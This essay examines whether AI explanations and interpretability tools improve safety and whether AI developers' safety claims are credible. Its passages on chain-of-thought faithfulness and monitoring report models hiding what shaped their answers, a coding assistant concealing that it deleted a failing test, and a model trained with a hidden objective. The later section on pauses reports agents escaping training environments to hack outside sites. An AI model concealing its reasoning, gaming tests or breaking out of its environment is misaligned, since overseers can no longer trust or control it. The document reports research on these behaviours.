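The 2024 results strengthen the objection. If plausible arguments can support either side of the question about robustness, a well-written sheet can make capability work look like safety work, and a reader cannot easily tell the difference. The defenders' reply depends on somebody reading the sheets critically and having evidence to check them against. A capabilities correlation is the kind of evidence such a reader could use, so a funder would do well to ask for both the researcher's explanation of why the work matters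 and the correlation for any benchmark the explanation relies on.

One clear advantage of the sheet is that it can cover work without a benchmark. Ren and his colleagues left out several areas for lack of established tests, including detecting hidden triggers in models and making models transparent. In those areas, a funder judging whether a project would improve safety has to rely more on argument or pay for experiments.

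## Whether explanations make AI systems safer

Transparency has no established safety benchmark, but many experiments have tested whether explanations persuade people, whether they are faithful (correctly describe how the model reached its output), and whether they help someone prevent harm. An explanation is a safety measure only if it helps prevent harm, and a persuasive or faithful explanation can fail to do so.

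### How a convincing explanation can fail

Suppose a hospital uses a program that estimates from a chest X-ray how likely a patient is to have pneumonia. Most of the pneumonia patients in its training data were old, so the program learned to infer age from bone density and reports a high likelihood for almost anyone over 80. Next to each estimate, it shows a heatmap that colors the parts of the X-ray that supposedly mattered most.

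If the heatmap colors the lungs, a doctor will probably find it convincing, because pneumonia is a lung disease. But the program relied on the bones, so the heatmap is unfaithful and makes the doctor less likely to notice a false alarm. If the heatmap colors the collarbones and spine, it is faithful, but it protects the patient only if the doctor looks at it, realizes that old bones are poor evidence of pneumonia and disregards the estimate.

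In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and several colleagues asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions and X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw heatmaps with the AI's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that really estimated the patient's age.

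The clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. With heatmaps, they still lowered it by about nine points, according to the trade site AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The biased models' heatmaps colored irrelevant areas such as bones, which exposed the bias to anyone who understood them, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. The cases were part of a survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients, but they might also have less time to study a heatmap.

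### Whether people catch more mistakes

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had appeared to help. In each one, the AI alone was more accurate than the people who used it. For example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time unaided and 74.6 percent with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. In such experiments, an explanation can raise accuracy just by getting people to accept more of the AI's answers, so higher accuracy doesn't show that they would notice its mistakes.

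Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for tasks on which the AI was about as good as they were. The participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions right. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments because they found no program that could produce reasonable ones. Each condition had about 100 participants after screening. The largest bonuses for the reviews required more than 90 percent accuracy, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

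On the beer reviews, participants averaged 82 percent accuracy alone and 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw the highlighted words, they averaged 88 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. But they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they did better even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to see.

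Explanations can make an AI system less safe even when its users' average accuracy stays the same. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, its users get 76 of those 80 right and correct 12 of its 20 mistakes, for a total of 88. With explanations, they get 78 of the 80 right but correct only 10 of the mistakes, so the total is still 88. If the two extra mistakes they fail to correct are missed cancers, and the two extra cases they get right are minor, the explanations have made the system more dangerous.

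People often like explanations that do not help them. In the beer task, 70 percent of participants who saw explanations written by an expert called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence, but the explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. In two of the three tasks in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), people were more likely to find the AI useful if they could interact with the explanations, but they performed no better and agreed with wrong predictions just as often. A developer who surveys users about an explanation therefore learns mainly whether it is persuasive.

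### What the combined evidence shows

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in a meta-analysis. To compare different tasks, he expressed each result as a standardized difference:

d = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation of accuracy

By convention, a difference of about 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium, according to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024).

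People who received AI advice with explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people who received AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the AI's answers. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations is 0.9 points, or less than one extra right answer in 100 decisions.

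Even this small gain may be an overestimate. The difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag also compared explanations that showed people which inputs influenced the answer, similar examples, or a change that would have altered the answer, and found no clear advantage for any of the three. But he measured overall accuracy, so his results cannot show whether people caught more of the AI's mistakes.

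Experiments with medical specialists let readers compare the effect of AI advice with that of explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each and offered some of them advice from GPT-4, by then an old model.

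| Experiment | Without AI | With the AI's answer | With an explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons' accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Clinicians' average error, from Nicolson and colleagues | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Radiologists' accuracy, from Spitzer and colleagues | Baseline | +5.0 points | +12.2 points |

Only the radiologists gained significantly from the explanations, which described GPT-4's reasoning step by step. But they also received better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a plain answer. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the explanations had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out many cases in which the advice could have made a difference, and another analysis, which adjusted for whether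 GPT-4 was right, still favored the explanations. The experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether the explanations or the better answers helped.

Another group of radiologists saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, these radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for those who saw a plain answer or step-by-step reasoning. Listing alternatives seems to have made a wrong answer more convincing here, even though it resembles good medical practice. For the clinicians who looked at ultrasound images, explanations slightly raised confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy, and some clinicians did worse with them.

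Other experiments have been more favorable. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal and found that explanations improved their performance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The effect can also depend on the user. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among people who do.

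*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that the results are mixed because explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer. If an AI states that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97, anyone can check the multiplication without trusting the AI. A heatmap over an image of a lung shows a doctor where to look, but not whether the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia is right.

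### Whether explanations match what the model did

A faithful explanation of a model should change when the model changes. Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's internal settings with random numbers, which destroyed its ability to recognize anything, and generated the heatmaps again. Some methods passed the test, but others produced heatmaps that looked much the same as before. A doctor could find such a heatmap convincing even though it barely depended on what the model had learned. Nicolson and colleagues still cite this finding as a reason to scrutinize the supposed benefits of explainable AI in medicine.

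Language models can explain themselves in words, and many now write a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hope to detect cheating or harmful plans by reading these steps, but this works only if the text reveals what influences the model's behavior.

Early tests of whether models' explanations reflect their reasoning were discouraging. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a justification that hid this. When Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, the models could still reach the correct answer, so the written steps were not always what produced it.

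Researchers at Anthropic tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favored answer C. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

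Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign is that a model answers "yes" to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another comparison that favored reasoning models, but that comparison tested only hints about what the user believed.

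These tests are limited because they compare a model's outputs under different conditions to infer what happened inside it, so they measure consistency more directly than computation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post that chains of thought may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"; *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites the post. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to plan a long cyberattack without writing down the steps. If so, the chain of thought would be most informative about the complicated behavior that developers fear most.

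A chain of thought can also be true but incomplete. *Lie to Me* describes research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", meaning how well an overseer can detect what matters from the reasoning. For example, a coding assistant might truthfully write that it edited a file so that all the tests would pass, but omit that the edit deleted the failing test. That explanation would not help the programmer catch the problem. Monitorability varied sharply between families of models, so a good result for one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

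### Whether looking inside a model helps detect danger

Some researchers skip the model's own account and examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites the activations, x, as a combination of a few features:

x ≈ f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>k</sub>d<sub>k</sub>

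Each d is a fixed pattern of activations and each f is its strength. For any one prompt, most strengths are zero. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept people can recognize, such as French or a request for a weapon.

A linear probe is much simpler. Researchers collect activations from prompts they have labeled harmful or harmless and find weights, w, that separate the two groups. The probe then flags a new prompt if

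w · x > t

where t is a threshold. It can raise an alarm without showing anyone which concepts the model used.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two methods detect harmful intent. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2, one of Google's openly available models, and tested them on 3,850 others. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen in training. Some of the harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a harmful prompt.

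The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A detector that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them well, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap, so the linear probe remained the better safety tool even though it explained less. Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, and suggested linear probes as a way to monitor leading models for unsafe behavior that takes little computation.

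The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences. Otherwise the linear probes might have learned to detect brackets. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this correction made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, but thought they could have found the problem by other means.

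Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well as sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders did better on a few individual datasets, but adding them to the simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they had wanted the autoencoders to do better. Promising results had repeatedly misled them, and the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong alternative.

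One possible reason is that autoencoders miss most of the features present. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features while accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A paper that reports only how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations could therefore make it look far more informative than it is.

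Some results are positive. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Later that year, Anthropic reported in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made it misbehave more often in some cases. This gave Anthropic reason to suspect that the model's good behavior in tests might depend partly on recognizing them. Neither result shows that explanations prevent harm in normal use, but both concern problems that would matter for existential safety.

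### Why explanations matter without a safety claim

Explanations can be worth having even if they never prevent a catastrophe. An explanation of a loan refusal gives the applicant a fair chance to challenge it, even if the bank repeats the mistake with someone else. Explanations can also support accountability by giving a court or an inspector something to compare with the bank's stated policy. Both uses require explanations that are faithful to the model, since an applicant given a false reason will challenge the wrong thing. Some explanations make a model look fairer than it is, a practice known as "fairwashing".

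An explanation that doesn't help doctors may still help developers, who use explanations for debugging, as Smith and colleagues did with their prompts. The heatmaps failed to help the clinicians, but a developer who looked through a hundred of them and saw bones highlighted in most could have rejected the model before any hospital used it.

Some researchers would prefer hospitals to rely on thorough testing, and Nicolson and colleagues note that testing is a more direct way to reach many of the same goals. A test on patients from several hospitals can reveal that a model gives too many false alarms, even if no one understands why. But if every hospital's records contain the same bias, the model could pass all the tests, and an explanation might be the only warning. The two methods work best together, and a developer who offers explanations instead of testing needs much stronger evidence for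 them than these experiments provide.

### What an explainability paper would have to show

A paper that presents explanations as a safety measure should name the harm and the person who is supposed to prevent it. It should compare people who see the AI's answer and an explanation with people who see the same answer and something simpler, such as the AI's confidence. Comparing them with unaided people would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the answer. The paper should also report results separately for cases in which the AI was wrong, with enough of those cases to make the results reliable. Testing a model with a known fault, as Jabbour and colleagues did, is a good way to get such cases.

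Tests of explanations should also use participants and tasks that resemble those in actual use. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* distinguishes tests that use only a computed score, simplified experiments with lay people, and tests in which experts do real tasks. Tests with experts are expensive, which is partly why they are uncommon. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a paper titled "Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans".

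Some safety claims also depend on whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's reasons. A developer who reads a chain of thought to find out whether a model is planning to deceive people needs to know that the text is faithful, and should test this by changing the model's reasons and checking whether the text changes too. A doctor who can confirm a program's diagnosis with a blood test does not need to know how the program reached it.

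Researchers who claim that their method reduces existential risk can test it without waiting for a catastrophe by training models with hidden goals and using the method to look for those goals. Their paper should report how many of the goals the method found, how often it raised a false alarm about an ordinary model, and whether a linear probe or a few direct questions would have worked as well. If the method succeeds, the claim should cover only models like those tested, because a more capable model might hide its goals better.

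## What AI developers claim about safety and what they do

Researchers can't test a company's sincerity with an experiment, as they can an explanation method, so they have to observe what developers publish, how many people they employ on safety and which promises they keep. This evidence is hard to interpret because a company that cares about safety and one that only wants to look careful have good reason to say the same things. One way to tell them apart is to look at how much a company gives up by taking each action.

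### What it costs to look safe

If a reputation for safety benefits all AI developers equally by attracting customers and recruits, and saying that safety comes first takes no effort, then committed and uncommitted developers have the same reason to say it. Both will say it, so people can't tell from the statement which developers are committed.

Now suppose outsiders ignore developers' statements and give the reputation only to those that run a visible safety program. The program costs 14 in staff and computing power. A committed developer values the results themselves at 8, so its net cost is 6, while an uncommitted developer has no use for them and bears the full 14.

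| Action | Gain for a committed developer | Gain for an uncommitted developer |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a statement | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Run the program | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 14 = −4 |

Only the committed developer runs the program, so running it is a costly signal, meaning an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted developer would lose by doing it. The signal works only while the reputation is worth between 6 and 14. If its value rose to 16, perhaps because investors had begun to care about safety, the uncommitted developer would gain 2 by running the program too, and the program would no longer distinguish the two developers. The public might still benefit, since research can be useful even if a company does it for publicity.

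A developer can also claim to run a program that does not exist. If the reputation is worth R, the chance of exposure is p and the penalty is F, the false claim brings an average gain of

R − pF

so it stops paying when F is greater than R/p. With a reputation worth 10 and a 20% chance of exposure, the penalty has to exceed 50. If the chance of exposure is 50%, a penalty above 20 is enough, and if it is 5%, the penalty has to exceed 200. Here the developer keeps whatever it gained before the exposure. If exposure also destroyed the reputation, that loss of 10 would count toward the 50.

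The numbers are invented, and the model is simplified. It divides developers into two kinds with settled attitudes, while a real company has founders, investors and researchers who disagree and change their minds. In the model, outsiders can see the program and judge its cost, and developers care only about average gains and losses and can pay the penalty. It doesn't cover whether the program makes AI safer. But it suggests two questions about a real safety claim: would the same act have benefited a company with no interest in safety, and who would find out if the claim were false?

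### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards. Existential safety covers a developer's plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

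The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the domains they knew about and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains. On its scale, an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

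No company got more than a C+ overall. The last column of the table gives the scores from a year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Score in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− | D+ | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | 2.10 |
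| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D | 1.76 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | C− | F | 1.06 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D− | 0.88 | C− | D− | F | 0.62 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | D− | F | not graded |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F | F | 0.37 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | not graded |

OpenAI's grade is a C+ in the report's text but a C on its scorecard. The C is probably right, because the other grades are all rounded down and a C+ starts at 2.3.

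Six of the seven companies graded in both years improved, although the report's most serious finding is that the leading companies have retreated from earlier commitments. A company can improve overall while weakening its commitments because safety frameworks are only one of the six domains, and better testing or disclosure can make up the difference. Some of the changes in grades may also be noise. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year, during which the institute added indicators and a new grader.

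The overall grade also combines very different concerns under the word "safety". Anthropic's D+ for existential safety is the joint highest in that domain, and its grades in the other five average about a B−. A customer who sees only Anthropic's overall C+ would not learn that the panel thought no leading company had a credible plan for controlling the systems it was building.

The graders noticed that no company had run controlled experiments on whether the flagship models in the Index help people do serious harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own tests. One grader thought companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly. The report connects this to safetywashing, since companies can present a product as safer than its rivals when it differs only marginally on the largest risks. Another grader doubted interpretability as a main strategy because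 "detection is not prevention".

### How far to trust the grades

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several graders share its worries about advanced AI. A panel that doubted those risks would probably have given existential safety less attention or graded it more generously. The grades are expert opinions from a known point of view, but readers can use the published evidence to form their own.

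Mistral told Axios that the scoring method penalizes companies that release their models for anyone to download. It argued that such releases let customers build the controls they need and let outsiders scrutinize the model. The objection is fair for some indicators, since a developer can't monitor software that runs on other people's computers. But Mistral could still have published a safety framework or answered the survey, and it did neither. Alibaba Cloud also offers downloadable models and didn't answer the survey, yet its score was more than twice Mistral's.

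The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that graders often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely says little about them, because companies decide what to disclose. The institute could not verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use, a limitation that matters to buyers.

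The Index depends heavily on trust in the survey answers, which came from five companies. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. OpenAI may be behind, or it may have applied a stricter standard to itself. Z.ai, which has no published framework, ticked every item on a list of emergency measures, including a full drill in the past year. The Index counts Z.ai's "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" as a strength, but outsiders cannot know whether the drill took place.

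Other answers are more credible because they make the company look worse. OpenAI said that outside testers finished their work only after the model was in broad use inside the company. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to tell the authorities if a model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the summary published with the model did not mention them. These changes may have been harmless, but few people would have known to ask about them without the survey.

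The Future of Life Institute hopes that visible grades will put pressure on companies' reputations. In the model, making a good reputation more valuable encourages companies to imitate a commitment to safety as well as to make one, so the Index helps most where it also makes false claims easier to expose. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies' participation in the survey "shows that they care". However, completing the survey takes little effort, and a company that cared only about its grade would also do it.

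### How many people work on safety

A safety team costs more than a statement, so its size should be informative. The survey asked companies how many technical staff they had on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Other laboratories had also refused to give figures to a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, who asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Mint carried her column in March 2026.

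Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 percent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the count of 119 safety staff at Anthropic materially understated how many people worked on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed across the company. xAI did not reply.

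The estimate could be too high or too low. The firm included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", researchers on temporary fellowships and outsiders who had reported faults for a reward, some of whom may do little safety work. It must also have missed safety staff who have no public profile or do not mention safety in it. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be only about 10 percent of the workforce.

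"Safety" is used broadly here to include security and users' mental health as well as alignment, so the number of people working to prevent extinction is presumably smaller. Anthropic's objection raises the same problem of definition. Many people now use "alignment" to include making a model follow instructions better, and if that counts as safety work, most of a company's staff could qualify as safety staff.

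Head counts are also a poor measure of results. According to the column, a core team of about a dozen people at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding. A small safety team could be just as productive if the company acted on its findings and gave it computing power, which is the easier of the two to promise in figures.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company gave itself four years to solve the problem and wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period. "Compute" means the chips and computing time used to train and run models. The announcement warned that such systems could lead to human extinction, so the commitment was specifically about existential safety.

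OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give safety work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured "to date" over four years has several possible meanings. If the company had secured 100,000 chips by then, it might have meant to provide 20,000 chips in each of the four years. It might also have meant 5,000 chips a year, a quarter as much in total, or 1,000 chips a year for three years and 17,000 in the last. The phrase "to date" also fixed the amount while the company kept growing. If OpenAI later had a million chips, 20,000 would be 2 percent of them.

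Less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. Leaders had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. One person said that nobody had told the team how the 20 percent would be calculated. The team published one paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas. In 2026, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team had received only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

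Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned from OpenAI and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also told colleagues in his parting message, quoted by Goldman (2024), that he was counting on them to change the culture. By August, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to the headline of Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

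OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. After Leike's resignation, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They described an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of new models than on theories about future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI also said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model may have more influence on it than a separate team would. But neither statement explains why leaders refused the chips while the team still existed.

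On the strictest reading of its announcement, OpenAI could still have argued that it had not broken its promise. The announcement dedicated the computing power to the problem and said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might have counted. The four years had also not ended. But outsiders can rely very little on a promise that a company can claim to be keeping after it closes the team the promise was meant to support.

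In the model's terms, OpenAI gained the reputation in July 2023 and would have paid most of the cost later. Exposing a false claim depended on employees who were afraid to speak. Kahn reports that OpenAI's departure agreements allowed it to take back former employees' shares if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Such a clause can deter people from speaking even if the company never enforces it. If it cut the chance of exposure from 20% to 5%, the penalty needed to deter a false claim would rise from 50 to 200.

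Protection for employees who report problems matters to anyone who wants to believe a safety claim. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. Its graders also found that Meta had reasonable rules on paper but enforced an agreement not to criticize the company.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause on its own if its models came too close to danger without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped this commitment. The Future of Life Institute describes the replacement as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One grader wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

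Other companies besides Anthropic also retreated. The Index reports that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behavior, that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has weakened its own. Commenting on the results, Stuart Russell complained to the Future of Life Institute that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

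Some argue that a pause should depend on competitors, because a careful developer who stops alone may only leave the most advanced work to less careful ones. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly took this position within days of each other in 2026. Both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that these proposals leave out what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

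The argument could be right, and a sincere company could accept it. Suppose a developer would lose 14 by pausing alone, because customers would move to its rivals, but only 6 in a joint pause. If its reputation is worth 10, even a sincere developer might join the others but refuse to pause first. An insincere developer would refuse too, so observers can't tell from the refusal which kind it is. They can't tell from its endorsement of a joint pause either, since a developer that expected the other companies never to agree could endorse one without giving anything up.

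Outsiders could detect Anthropic's broken promise more easily than OpenAI's. Anyone can compare Anthropic's new policy with the old one, while OpenAI's failure to provide the chips became known mainly because insiders talked. A company that changes its rules publicly does not mislead anyone about its current policy, so calling the change safetywashing would be unfair unless the company kept taking credit for the old promise. But people who had joined Anthropic or supported it because of the earlier commitment could not undo their decisions. A company that can rewrite a promise before it becomes hard to keep gains the reputation immediately and may never have to give anything up for it.

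Enforcement within the companies is also weak. The graders noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and they could not identify a body at Google DeepMind that could stop a release over executives' objections.

### Stopping work and admitting inspectors

An OpenAI spokesperson said in the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (September 2026) that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Such a pause is better evidence of commitment than a statement, because the company must still pay for idle chips and researchers while its rivals keep working.

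How much better depends on whether an uncommitted company would have done the same. The Associated Press reports that in the preceding months AI agents from leading laboratories had got out of the companies' training environments and hacked into outside websites. The evaluation company Transluce had just revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government sites. A company in that position has reason to pause regardless of its views on extinction, because another incident could bring lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. The pause was probably costly and prudent, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop if only its own researchers knew of a danger.

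A pause before any public incident would be more informative, especially if the company published its conditions for resuming and kept to them. Withholding a finished model would also be a stronger signal than interrupting an unfinished one, because the company would already have paid to build it and would be giving up the sales. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding a model because it is dangerous, unreliable or too expensive to run.

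Admitting inspectors differs from the other two signals because it mainly affects the chance of exposure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in an essay that the nonprofit evaluator METR could help vet the company's safety practices. He and Altman have both spoken of "embedded" evaluators working inside the laboratories. If such access raised the chance of exposing a false claim from 20% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter one would fall from 50 to 20. A developer with much to hide would risk a lot by granting real access, so granting it could be the most convincing signal of the three.

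But it is unclear how much evaluators would see or what they could publish. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the term "embedded evaluators" was ambiguous even to people in the field. He asked whether such evaluators could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. He also said the companies were offering to choose their own evaluators and set the terms of the audits, rather than asking for more oversight by his former agency. Andrew Strait, who had recently left the UK institute, said AI has no universal testing standards like those in aviation or finance.

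In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that outside testers' pre-release results are confidential unless it approves their publication, and that it has the final say on what appears in its own reports. It added that METR had published one evaluation after OpenAI reviewed it, and that METR had said the changes did not affect its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of outside tests and also has the final say on what they include. Both companies offer to pay outside testers. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish is much less likely to expose problems than one who does not, though none of this proves that an evaluator has hidden anything.

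### Warnings of danger as marketing

Developers have also begun to say that their own products are dangerous. Such a warning can still be safetywashing if a company uses it to present itself as the one responsible enough to build AI.

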